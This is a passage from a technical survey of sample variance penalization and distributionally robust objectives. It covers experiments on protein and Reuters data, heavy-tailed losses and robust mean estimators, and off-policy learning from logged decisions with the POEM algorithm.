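At ρ = 100,000, the classifier found about 11,000 more of the corpus's 120,000 economics stories than ERM did, but it also produced about 4,000 more false alarms. Across all four topics, recall rose from 91.0% to 93.4% and precision from 92.7% to 94.2%. At ρ = 1,000,000, precision on economics fell sharply. As with the protein data, the average logistic risk rose with ρ while the classification results improved.

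Overfitting, which SVP guards against, played little part in this task. ERM's recall on economics was 67.5% on the training stories and 67.6% on the test stories, and its precision differed by no more than 0.1 points. SVP's gain must therefore come mainly from the change in the training objective, which would have favoured a different classifier even with unlimited data.

### Penalties larger than the sample

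In both experiments, the best value of ρ exceeded the number of training examples. At such large values, the robust objective can differ from the SVP objective, because the two agree only if no loss is more than √(n/(2ρ)) standard deviations below the average.

| Data | n | ρ | Equivalent λ | λ/√n | Largest distance below the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 5,931 | 100 | 14 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
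| Proteins | 5,931 | 1,000 | 45 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Proteins | 5,931 | 10,000 | 141 | 1.84 | 0.54 |
| Reuters | 80,441 | 1,000 | 45 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Reuters | 80,441 | 100,000 | 447 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

The protein results allow a rough check of this condition. At ρ = 1,000 the average training loss is 0.178. Logistic losses cannot be negative, so none is more than 0.178 below the average, and the condition holds if the standard deviation is at least 0.103. The 4.5% of training examples that the classifier gets wrong have losses above 0.69, which alone makes the standard deviation about 0.11. The robust objective therefore equals SVP's at this setting, with a λ of 45.

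At ρ = 10,000, the average training loss is 0.283, so the condition holds only if the standard deviation of the losses is at least 0.52. Only 2.4% of the examples are misclassified, and their typical loss would have to be nearly 3, even if the other losses were as spread out as possible. A loss of 3 means the correct label has a predicted probability of 5%. The robust objective puts its greatest weight on such examples, so losses that large are unlikely and the condition almost certainly fails. The objective then gives no weight to the easiest examples, and its weights are as uneven as if it averaged equally over about 1,360 of the 5,931 examples and left out the rest.

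The classifier that minimises the average loss plus λ standard errors is thus not the best one for the protein data. But SVP itself accounts for most of the gain, since the error fell from 6.39% to 5.92% at the two settings where the objectives agree.

If ρ grows in proportion to n, the penalty does not vanish, and the method converges to the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss instead of the lowest risk. For this setting, *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites 2018 work by Duchi and Namkoong that gives guarantees for the highest losses and for fairness.

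### The rare-class explanation

Duchi and Namkoong attribute the gains to rare classes. ERM does poorly on them, which makes the losses vary, and the penalty corrects this. If so, a simpler correction might work as well, such as lowering the probability threshold for predicting the rare class.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes TERM, which minimises the logarithm of the average of exp(tℓ), divided by t, where ℓ is the loss, and so emphasises high losses when t is positive. The paper also compared the robust objective with ERM on the protein data. At the usual threshold of one half, the robust objective again did slightly better, with a test accuracy of 93.9% against 93.4%, and 84.4% against 82.2% on the rare class. The standard errors of the overall accuracies were 0.3 to 0.4 points. Another linear classifier, the support vector machine, reached 93.7%. Its loss is exactly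 zero for confident correct answers, so it ignores easy examples much as the robust objective does at large ρ.

The paper then moved the thresholds of ERM and the robust method so that their validation accuracy on the rare class matched that of TERM with t = 50. The table gives the resulting test accuracies.

| | Threshold | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.26 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
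| Robust objective | 0.49 | 91.7% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| TERM, t = 50 | 0.50 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.4% |

Moving the threshold improves ERM's accuracy on the rare class more than the robust objective does by itself. At equal accuracy on the rare class, though, the robust classifier is 1.1 points more accurate on the common class, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Class imbalance therefore explains much but not all of the improvement. The Reuters results suggest the same. If ERM's probabilities are accurate, moving the threshold away from one half to raise recall also raises the total number of errors, but the robust objective lowered that total on Reuters.

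*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) used a harder version of the protein task. It removed most of the rare class from the training data, leaving one rare example for every 20 common ones, and in other runs it randomly shuffled the labels of 30% of the examples. The table gives accuracy on the rare class, with overall accuracy in brackets. Focal loss is a classification loss that gives less weight to easy examples.

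| | 1:4, clean | 1:20, clean | 1:4, noisy | 1:20, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2% (93.4%) | 50.3% (88.8%) | 65.6% (91.1%) | 24.0% (83.1%) |
| Robust objective | 84.4% (93.9%) | 62.2% (90.6%) | 63.4% (90.7%) | 5.1% (79.2%) |
| Focal loss | 83.4% (93.7%) | 80.6% (91.8%) | 63.8% (90.8%) | 56.5% (89.0%) |

With clean labels, the robust objective's advantage over ERM grows with the imbalance, but focal loss does far better on the rare class. With noisy labels, the robust objective does worse than ERM, and the resulting classifier identifies almost none of the rare class when the data are also imbalanced. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss, so the worst-case weights increase its influence just as they do for a hard example.

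### Choosing the penalty strength

The values of ρ that worked best on the protein and Reuters data correspond to λ = 141 and λ = 447. These are far above the 2.5 that Maurer and Pontil used in their simulation, and the value of about 4.5 that the finite-class bound gives for the simulation's 500 predictors at δ = 0.05. No bound gives a useful guarantee at such large values. The last term of Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee, 19ρ/(3n), is 10.7 for the protein data and 7.9 for Reuters, and a guarantee above 1 is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1.

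Analysts therefore choose the penalty on validation data, as Shivaswamy and Jebara did, and the result depends on which measure they use. On the protein data, logistic risk rose at every step from ERM to ρ = 10,000. An analyst who chose ρ by validation logistic risk would pick ERM, while one who chose it by validation error would tend to pick the largest ρ in the table. The choice of measure matters more than the difference between the methods. The theoretical guarantee is a low expected value of the loss that the penalty uses, but ERM did better by that measure on both real datasets, and the improvement was in the error rate.

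Validation error is also imprecise. An error rate of 6% measured on 659 examples has a standard error of 0.9 points, more than the 0.7-point gain on the protein data. Comparing both classifiers on the same examples reduces this noise, and averaging over many splits reduces it further, although the splits overlap and so are not independent. Duchi and Namkoong report test results for each ρ, so picking the best one afterwards slightly overstates the method's performance. All three values in the table beat ERM, so the direction of the result does not depend on that choice.

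Someone who tunes the penalty on a small sample and then trains on a larger one has to decide what to keep fixed. The reasoning behind SVP implies fixing λ or ρ, so that the penalty shrinks as n grows. If the gain comes from a better training objective, ρ/n should be fixed instead. The best values of ρ/n in the tables were 1.7 for the protein data and 1.2 for Reuters, although n differed by a factor of 14. This fits keeping ρ/n fixed, but the evidence is weak because each experiment tried values of ρ a factor of ten apart.

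### Neural networks

Large neural networks can often fit every training example almost perfectly. All the losses are then close to zero, and so are their average, standard deviation and worst-case weighted average. Such a network nearly minimises the ERM, SVP and robust objectives, so the penalty can affect the result only by changing the path that training takes.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies algorithms that repeatedly reweight the training examples, including several robust objectives. It explains theoretically why such algorithms have not significantly improved on ERM in applications where the test data differ from the training data. Adding regularisation does not help if it is too weak to affect training accuracy much. *Contextures* (2025) reports that reweighting and robust objectives overfit easily and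 usually need early stopping or much stronger regularisation than ERM. It also describes a large empirical study in which reweighting was no better than ERM on most real datasets. The researchers who ran it argued that earlier work had found gains only because it had not tuned ERM enough.

These results are indirect evidence because they concern a change between training and test data, which SVP does not try to address. But the problem that arises when all losses reach zero also applies to SVP. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent* is more favourable to robust objectives, which it says often produce better models than ERM. It also notes that many algorithms for these objectives have to maintain a probability for every example in the dataset, which is an obstacle to using them in deep learning.

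Recent work on variance and neural networks mostly concerns kinds of variance other than the one SVP penalises. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ranked Set Sampling-Based Multilayer Perceptron*, derive a bound that grows with the variance of the empirical risk, which resembles the motivation for SVP. To reduce this variance, they sort small random groups of examples and pick one from each group by rank, so that each training set covers the data more evenly, and then combine 51 networks trained on such sets. This was more accurate on their benchmark datasets than the same procedure with ordinary random sampling. Both versions minimise the average loss, so the experiment does not test a variance penalty.

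*Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) adds a variance penalty to the training loss to make results more similar across training runs. It penalises the variance of the network's raw outputs among examples of the same class in a small batch. A network with a loss of 0.1 on every example of one class and 1.5 on every example of another could have a penalty of zero under this method, but SVP would penalise it heavily.

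*RVPO* (2026) adds a variance penalty when training language models with several reward objectives, to discourage a model from neglecting any one of them. The penalty applies to variance between objectives rather than between examples, like the penalties on differences between groups. In tests of a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, performance went up and down as the penalty coefficient increased. Each setting in this comparison had only one training run, so some of this variation may be chance. The chosen coefficient, 1.0, was also run with five random seeds.

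## Heavy-tailed losses

The guarantees for SVP assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, but squared error, the logistic loss and financial losses have no upper bound. A variance penalty sometimes helps most where losses vary most, but the large losses there also make the penalty unreliable.

### Large variance and heavy tails

Variance depends partly on the units of the loss. A loss that is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability has a variance of 250,000, but dividing it by 1,000 gives the coin flip from the earlier examples, so all the earlier results apply.

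A heavy-tailed loss takes extreme values too often for exponential bounds like Hoeffding's to hold. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the loss exceeds x with probability x^(−β) for x ≥ 1. A smaller tail index β means a heavier tail, and the expected k-th power of the loss is finite only if k < β.

| Tail index β | Mean loss | Variance of the loss | Variance of the sample variance | Median of the largest of 1,000 losses |
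|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.10 | finite | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | infinite | 11 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | infinite | undefined | 128 |

At β = 3 the variance is finite, but the sample variance is an erratic estimate of it. At β = 1.5 the variance is infinite, and the sample variance grows without limit as the sample grows. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, give financial returns and bursts of telecommunications traffic as examples of heavy-tailed data. Large importance weights in logged data have a similar effect.

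### A rare large loss

Suppose predictor A always has a loss of 0.30. Predictor B has a loss of 0.2 on 99 examples in 100 and 20.2 on the 100th, so its risk is 0.40 and its standard deviation is about 2. B's loss is bounded, but the rare value is about ten standard deviations above the mean, so in samples of a few hundred it behaves like a heavy-tailed loss. The table shows how often each method picks B, the worse predictor.

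| n | ERM | SVP, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 61% |
| 250 | 29% | 8% |
| 500 | 12% | 4% |
| 2,500 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

With 250 examples, each rare loss adds 0.08 to B's average. ERM picks B if the sample contains at most one rare loss, since a single one raises the average only to 0.28. SVP picks B only if the sample contains none. A single loss that lies D above n − 1 equal losses raises both the average and the standard error by D/n, so it raises the SVP objective by (1 + λ)D/n. With λ = 1, one rare loss therefore raises B's objective from 0.20 to 0.36.

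With 50 examples, both methods reject B if the sample contains at least one rare loss. But three in five samples contain none, and in those samples B has a lower average loss than A and zero variance. Increasing λ does not help, because the penalty on B is zero. The same applies to the 8% of samples that contain no rare loss at n = 250.

The penalty can also hurt. If A's loss were 0.50, B would be the better predictor. With 250 examples, ERM would wrongly pick A 24% of the time, compared with 46% for SVP with λ = 1 and 71% for SVP with λ = 2.5.

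### Why the bounds fail

The empirical Bernstein bound remains valid for B if the user knows the range of the losses. A range of 20 multiplies the last term of the bound by 20, to 0.69 for 250 examples and δ = 0.05. If the sample contains no rare loss, the upper limit on B's risk is 0.89, which is correct but too loose for a comparison with A.

SVP leaves out this last term, the only one in this example that accounts for losses that have not yet occurred. If the losses are unbounded, the term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

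Tighter bounds do not solve the problem. Suppose B's loss is 0.2 on each of 250 examples and the user knows only that no loss exceeds 20.2. The best betting interval for B then has an upper limit of 0.44. With the same ceiling, A's upper limit is 0.54, so a user who compares the two limits still picks B. The user would have reason to pick A only if they knew from another source that A cannot have a loss of 20.2.

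The sample variance is also unstable. B's true variance is 3.96. With 250 examples, the sample variance is 0 in 8% of samples, 1.6 in another 20%, and 7.9 or more in 11%. Maurer and Pontil's bound on the standard deviation has a margin of 3.1 here, which exceeds the standard deviation.

Olivier Catoni's *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) shows that the accuracy of a variance estimate depends on the kurtosis, a measure based on the fourth power of the loss. The kurtosis is infinite for a Pareto loss with β = 3.

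The average has a milder version of the same problem. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that if we know only that the variance σ² is finite, the best general bound on the error of the average is essentially Chebyshev's, σ/√(nδ). For bounded or normally distributed losses, the bound depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ). The difference matters most for large classes, because the union bound divides δ by the number of predictors. For 100 predictors with σ = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's bound gives a margin of 0.45, compared with 0.04 for normally distributed losses.

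### Outliers that are errors

Suppose the losses of 20.2 come from mistyped labels and B's true loss is always 0.2, so B is the better predictor. With 250 examples, ERM rejects B 71% of the time and SVP rejects it 92% of the time. The data are the same as before, so no rule that uses only the losses can get both cases right.

SVP can weight an outlying training example up to 1 + λ times as heavily as ERM does. With λ = 2.5, a mistyped label can therefore have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the model. The convex version, a robust objective, does not prevent this, because at moderate ρ it equals the SVP objective when one loss is very high and the rest are similar. This is consistent with the results of the protein experiment with shuffled labels, where the robust objective did worse than ERM.

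One remedy is DORO, a version of the robust objective that discards a fixed fraction of the largest losses. It would also discard genuine rare losses like those of B in the first example. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes itself as the start of the formal study of robust objectives when the training data contain outliers. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose the set of alternative distributions to suit the loss. They report strong results on inventory planning with heavy-tailed demand and on regression with corrupted data. Their theory covers sub-Weibull losses, which have lighter tails than Pareto losses because all their moments are finite.

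### Mean plus standard deviation without a variance estimate

Holland (2023), in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling*, aims to minimise the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, assuming only that the variance is finite. The method does not estimate the variance. It adapts a technique for estimating a mean, in which the program chooses a location a and a scale b along with the predictor. With the settings in Holland's experiments, and after division by a constant, the objective is

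a + b + c · (b/n) Σ ρ( (ℓᵢ − a)/b ), where ρ(x) = √(x² + 1) − 1 and c = ln n / β₀.

Here β₀ is a constant, which Holland sets to 0.9 for the real datasets. The function ρ is close to x²/2 for small x and close to |x| for large x. Losses within about b of a therefore contribute roughly in proportion to their squared distance from a, as in a variance, while more distant losses contribute only in proportion to their distance. The sum falls as b grows, while the separate term b rises, so minimising over b sets the scale without a variance estimate.

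If b is large compared with the spread of the losses, replacing ρ(x) with x²/2 and minimising over a and b gives the mean plus √(2c − 1) standard deviations. For n = 100 and β₀ = 0.9, this multiplier is about 3.0, compared with 0.25 for SVP with λ = 2.5. Holland's multiplier also grows slowly with n, while SVP's shrinks. Holland's method is therefore closer to a fixed preference for steady losses than to SVP, and Holland states that the goal is not to minimise the expected loss.

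The gain in robustness comes from a cap on the weights. Each example's weight is c/n times the slope of ρ, and that slope is never above 1. With 100 examples, no loss can have more than 5.1 times its ERM weight, however extreme it is. By contrast, minimising the sample mean plus three sample standard deviations directly could give a single outlier about 31 times its ERM weight. As in SVP, losses well below average have negative weights, and Holland proves that the objective is not convex in general, even if the loss is.

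Holland first tested the method on 100 points in a plane, from two classes that a line could nearly separate, with one point moved far away. The comparison included ERM, the chi-square robust objective and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the worst few per cent of losses. For every β₀ that Holland tried, the new method's mean plus standard deviation of the loss on the training data was at least as low as any other method's. Its error rate was also good, although it converged more slowly.

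The second test used linear classifiers on four public datasets, two of them image collections, with five random splits each. On three of the datasets, the new method's mean plus standard deviation on test data was far better than ERM's. It also matched or beat the best settings of CVaR and the robust objective, which Holland identified in hindsight. On the fourth, Fashion-MNIST, it did worse, though Holland reports that finer tuning closes the gap.

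These results show that the method achieves the low standard deviation it aims for. They are weaker evidence about heavy tails, because ERM does not aim for a low standard deviation and Holland does not show that the losses on the four datasets are heavy-tailed. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that theoretical guarantees for CVaR under genuinely heavy tails remain largely open.

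### Heavy-tailed rewards

In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2026) study rewards that are never negative but can be very large. The loss is minus the reward, so it is never above zero, and the outliers are unusually large gains. The goal is a cautious estimate of the mean reward μ that exceeds μ with probability at most about e^(−s). The highest estimate with this guarantee is the least conservative and therefore the most useful.

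Subtracting a fixed margin Δ from the average works poorly because one windfall larger than about Δn raises the average by more than Δ, and the probability of such a windfall falls only as a power of n. A common robust objective based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, has the same problem because in the standard case it equals the average minus a fixed margin, with a floor at zero.

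The variance-regularised estimate is the average minus √(2s) standard errors, so it corresponds to SVP with λ = √(2s). Van Parys and Zwart prove that if the variance is finite and s grows more slowly than n, this estimate exceeds μ with probability e^(−s(1+o(1))), where o(1) tends to zero. Unlike the fixed margin, the penalty protects against windfalls, because a windfall of size D adds about D/n to the average but also about λD/n to the penalty.

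For λ above 1, a single very large reward lowers the estimate because it raises the penalty more than the average. Suppose a sample has 99 rewards of 1 and one of 101. The average is 2 and the standard error is 1, so with λ = 2.5 the estimate is −0.5, although every reward is at least 1.

Van Parys and Zwart's Proposition 2.4 gives the cost of this over-correction. The probability that the estimate falls more than b below μ is at least about

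n · Pr( reward > bn/√(2s) ),

which falls only as a power of n for Pareto-like rewards. The corresponding probability for the plain average falls exponentially. For a Pareto reward with β = 3, b = 0.3, s = √n/10 and n = 1,000, the formula gives about 0.06%. The over-correction is therefore rare at this sample size, but it becomes the dominant source of large underestimates as n grows.

The estimate that Van Parys and Zwart recommend uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the lowest mean reward over all distributions Q on the non-negative numbers whose divergence KL(Pₙ‖Q) from the sample distribution Pₙ is at most r = s/n. By duality, it equals

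the maximum over α ≥ 0 of e^(−r) · exp( average of ln(α + rewardᵢ) ) − α.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, a very large reward adds little to the estimate but never lowers it. In the sample with one reward of 101, the estimate is 1.02 at the same s. The chi-square robust objective gives that reward zero weight, and its estimate is 1.00.

Three results support the Kullback–Leibler estimate. For every distribution of non-negative rewards, even one with infinite variance, it exceeds μ with probability at most (e·s·ln n + e²)e^(−s) if s > 1 and n ≥ 2. With 1,000 examples, a failure probability of 5% requires s ≈ 8.1, or λ ≈ 4. The probability that the estimate falls well below μ shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as for the plain average. For Pareto-like rewards, any other estimate with the same guarantee for all distributions is, with probability tending to 1, no higher than a Kullback–Leibler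 estimate with a slightly smaller radius.

Bennouna and Van Parys showed that variance regularisation and the Kullback–Leibler estimate are equivalent in large samples when rewards are bounded, so the difference between them comes from heavy tails. In simulations with a Pareto reward and β = 3, the Kullback–Leibler estimate fell more than 0.3 below the mean far less often than the variance-regularised one as n grew.

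### Heavy-tailed harms

The optimality result does not carry over to harms, which are nonnegative losses with no upper bound. The user now needs an upper estimate of the mean loss. A distribution close to the sample distribution can place a tiny probability ε on an arbitrarily large loss, which adds only about ε to the divergence. The worst-case mean is therefore infinite for every positive radius.

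The betting argument explains why the two cases differ. A gambler who wants to reject a mean reward that is too low bets on high rewards, and can limit how much money is at risk because no reward is below zero. Rejecting a mean loss that is too high requires betting on low losses, and one huge loss could then cost the gambler more than any fixed amount of money, so the only safe stake is zero. Van Parys and Zwart note that losses with heavy tails in both directions require at least an extra assumption, such as a finite moment of some order above 1.

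Restricting the robust objective to reweightings of the sample makes it finite but does not account for losses absent from the sample. If the sample does not contain the rare loss, every reweighting gives predictor B an average loss of 0.2.

Variance regularisation keeps some of its safety when losses are heavy-tailed. The limit theorem behind it applies to variables of either sign, so for harms with finite variance the SVP objective falls below the true risk with probability e^(−s(1+o(1))) in large samples. This probability can be much higher in small samples. For λ = 2.5, e^(−s) is 4.4%, but predictor B's objective is below its risk of 0.40 in 8% of samples of size 250 and 61% of samples of size 50.

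Over-correction is worse for losses than for rewards. A large reward raises both the average and the penalty, which partly cancel, but a large loss raises the average loss and the penalty, which both count against the predictor. Suppose a good predictor has Pareto losses with β = 3 and a mean of 1.5, and a worse predictor always has a loss of 1.8. With 1,000 examples, ERM picks the worse predictor only if one loss exceeds about 300, which happens in about 0.004% of samples. SVP with λ = 2.5 picks it if one loss exceeds about 84, which happens in about 0.2% of samples, nearly fifty times as often.

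### Robust estimates of the mean

Another approach keeps ERM's goal but replaces the average loss with an estimate that outliers affect less. Median-of-means divides the sample into blocks, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of the averages. A few extreme losses can distort only a few of these averages. Lugosi and Mendelson show that with 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, the error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution with a finite variance.

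Catoni's estimator is the value μ̂ that solves

Σ φ( α(ℓᵢ − μ̂) ) = 0,

where φ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and φ(−x) = −φ(x). If φ(x) were x, the solution would be the average. Since φ grows only logarithmically, a very large loss has a limited pull. The user sets α from δ, n and an upper bound on the variance.

The next table gives the guaranteed error in units of σ/√n for large samples. The last column is the guarantee for 100 predictors at once.

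| Estimate | One predictor, δ = 0.05 | 100 predictors, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (Chebyshev) | 4.5 | 44.7 |
| Median-of-means | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Catoni, variance known | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The guarantee for median-of-means is better than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.6%, so the method is more useful for choosing from a large class than for estimating one risk. Unlike Catoni's estimator, it does not require a bound on the variance.

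Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, choose the predictor with the lowest Catoni estimate of risk. For a finite class of M predictors, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most about 2√(2v ln(M/δ)/n), where v is a known upper bound on the variance of every predictor's loss. They extend the result to infinite classes. Their guarantee depends on the largest loss variance in the class, whereas SVP's depends on the best predictor's, so a single predictor with a high-variance loss weakens theirs.

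The method was tested on linear regression with five inputs and Pareto noise. The table shows how much larger the excess risk of least squares was than that of the method, in per cent, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Tail index of the noise | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 3,872 | 223 | 143 |
| 3.01 | 138 | 53 | 64 |
| 4.01 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| 6.01 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Catoni's estimator did better in every setting, and much better when the tails were heavy. With squared error, the variance of the loss is finite only if the tail index of the noise is above 4. The largest gains are therefore in cases where the paper's guarantee does not apply.

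The design also avoids a possible drawback of the method. Because the noise is skewed, limiting the influence of large errors would normally shift the predictions away from the mean. But the inputs average zero and the model has no intercept, so no parameter could produce this shift.

When the large losses are genuine, median-of-means can favour the worse predictor, as it does with B over A. With 250 examples in 25 blocks, few blocks contain a rare loss, so the median-of-means estimate for B is 0.2 and the method practically always picks B. ERM picks B 29% of the time. Even with 2,500 examples, median-of-means picks B about 8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for ERM. Catoni's estimator with the correct variance and δ = 0.05 limits B's rare losses only slightly, and with 250 examples it picks B in the same samples as ERM. If the large losses come from mistyped labels, median-of-means practically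 always makes the right choice.

### Losses without a variance

If the loss has infinite variance but its expected p-th power is finite for some p between 1 and 2, no method can estimate the mean of every such loss with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Lugosi and Mendelson show that the best possible rate is n^(−(p−1)/p), and that median-of-means achieves it. For p = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many examples.

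SVP can still be applied when the best predictor's loss has infinite variance, but its guarantee, which depends on that variance, is then vacuous. For a Pareto loss with β = 1.5, the sample standard deviation grows roughly like n^(1/6), so the penalty shrinks like n^(−1/3), at about the same rate as the error of the sample mean.

*A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends Catoni's estimator to such losses, and Fang and colleagues use an estimator of this kind to choose a predictor. For a finite class, the predictor's excess risk is of order (ln(M/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p), and this dependence on n is the best possible for estimating a single mean. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) applies similar methods to transformers and obtains an excess risk of roughly n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)) when the inputs have a tail index β above 2. At β = 3, this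 is 1/√n.

Computing the estimate for every predictor is impractical when the class has continuous parameters, so Fang and colleagues follow the derivative of the estimate instead. This gives each example a weight proportional to the slope of φ at α(ℓᵢ − μ̂). In Catoni's original version, a loss at μ̂ has a relative weight of 1, a loss 1/α above it has 0.8, and a loss 10/α above it has 0.18. SVP instead gives larger losses more weight.

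In their experiments, the method had lower errors than plain gradient descent or truncating large gradients when the noise was heavy-tailed. It also did better than a multivariate relative of median-of-means. Training a small neural network took about 30% longer than with plain gradient descent. The noise in these tests was symmetric around zero, so reducing the influence of large errors did not bias the predictions. With skewed noise, or with a rare loss like B's, the same weights would pull the model towards the typical case and away from the mean.

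## Learning from logged decisions

In the problems so far, the analyst can compute the loss of every predictor on every training example, but a log of past decisions does not allow this. If a website showed a visitor advert A, the log records whether they clicked on A, but not whether they would have clicked on B. Any estimate of how B would have done is noisy, and how noisy depends on how often the old system showed B. SVP suits this setting because the sample variance measures that noise.

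### Importance weights

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, often depending on a context such as what the site knows about the visitor. The logging policy produced the log. To score a new policy, an analyst multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's reward. If the logging policy takes an action with probability p and the new policy takes it with probability q, the action appears in a share p of the records, and the weight q/p corrects this share to q.

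Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 40%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The logging policy chose at random, picking A 99% of the time and B 1%, and the log has 1,000 records. The analyst compares the policies "always A" and "always B". Each B record has a weight of 100, so each success with B adds 0.1 to B's estimated reward. The log should contain about ten B records, about four of them successes.

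The plain estimate ranks B above A if B has six or more successes, and about half of the time if B has five. It ranks B above A in about 30% of logs overall. The standard error is 0.20 for B's estimate and 0.016 for A's.

When maximising reward, SVP picks the policy with the highest average minus λ standard errors. With k successes and λ = 1, B scores about (k − √k)/10, while A scores about 0.484. B now needs at least eight successes to be chosen, which happens in about 5% of logs. With λ = 2.5 it needs about fourteen, which happens in fewer than one log in 10,000.

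SVP has the same weakness here as in the coin-flip problems. If B's true reward were 0.6, the plain estimate would wrongly pick A about 37% of the time, and SVP with λ = 1 would do so about 75% of the time.

More actions make the plain estimate worse. Suppose the logging policy chose action A half the time and each of fifty other actions 1% of the time, and each of the fifty has a reward of 0.4. The plain estimate almost always picks one of the fifty. SVP picks one of them in more than 90% of logs with λ = 1, but in only about 0.5% with λ = 2.5.

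Sample variance penalization can be expected to help more often with logged decisions than in ordinary prediction, because high variance tends to go with low reward. The variance is high for actions that the logging policy rarely took, and a competent logging policy rarely takes bad actions. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, pessimism worked well when at least one good option was well tested. A log from a working system usually meets that condition, but a log from a poor system may not.

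### Counterfactual risk minimization

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, applied SVP to importance-weighted losses. They scale the losses to lie between −1 (the best outcome) and 0, and clip the weights by replacing any weight above a chosen limit M with M. Let uᵢ be the loss on record i times its clipped weight. Their method selects the policy with the lowest average uᵢ plus λ times the standard error of that average. At λ = 0 this is ERM on the weighted losses, known as inverse propensity scoring.

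Their bound follows from Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound for infinite classes, which applies because 1 + uᵢ/M lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying through by M gives the same bound for the uᵢ, except that its last term is M times as large. The result is still an upper bound on the true risk, even though the uᵢ use clipped weights, because no loss is above zero and so clipping can only raise a policy's estimated risk.

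For the two policies in the example, with M = 100 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class version of the last term is 1.02. No reward exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. As in ordinary SVP, the objective leaves this term out.

If λ is too large, the learner can select a policy that gives zero probability to every recorded action, a problem that ordinary SVP does not have. Such a policy has uᵢ = 0 on every record, so its objective is exactly 0, which is the minimum if the penalty makes every other objective positive. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore suggest keeping λ small enough that the logging policy's objective stays negative. In the example, the logging policy has an average reward of about 0.5 and a standard error of 0.016, so λ must be below about 32.

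They select λ on a quarter of the log, using the unclipped estimate as the validation score. That score has the same noise that the penalty is supposed to control. In the example, a quarter of the log would contain two or three records of B.

### The POEM algorithm

Swaminathan and Joachims named their training algorithm Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM). Its policies choose action y in context x with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(x, y)), where φ lists features of the context and action and w contains the parameters. Small random batches cannot give an unbiased gradient because the standard deviation depends on all records at once. POEM therefore uses majorisation, which replaces a difficult function with a simpler one that lies above it and touches it at the current parameters.

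Let V₀ and ū₀ be the sample variance and average of the uᵢ at the current parameters. The square root is concave, so its tangent lies above it:

√V ≤ √V₀/2 + V/(2√V₀).

The variance V equals (Σuᵢ² − nū²)/(n − 1). The function −ū² is also concave, so it is at most ū₀² − 2ū₀ū. The resulting upper bound contains only sums of uᵢ and uᵢ² over the records, and small batches can estimate the gradients of such sums without bias. In each update, the gradient of uᵢ has the multiplier

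1 + λ√n (uᵢ − ū₀) / ((n − 1)√V₀).

SVP gives each training example a weight, computed with the average and the standard deviation held fixed. After each pass through the data, POEM recomputes both from all records.

The penalty can also discourage successful actions. If the policy is "always B" and B has k successes in the log, the multiplier on each successful record is about 1 − λ/√k. When k is less than λ², the multiplier is negative, so training lowers the probability of B because B succeeded. At λ = 2.5, this happens with six or fewer successes.

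### The 2015 experiments

Swaminathan and Joachims built artificial logs from four datasets in which each example has several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled training data and used it to label the training examples four times. The log recorded only how many labels were wrong, not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs in which the training algorithm used the full log at each step.

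| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per example | 6 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Weighted ERM | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Trained on the true labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM was significantly better than weighted ERM on all four datasets. Weighted ERM already achieved most of POEM's gain over the logging policy, and the variance penalty added 22% on TMC but 3% or less on the other three. Duchi and Namkoong later used the Reuters collection, one of the four, with full labels.

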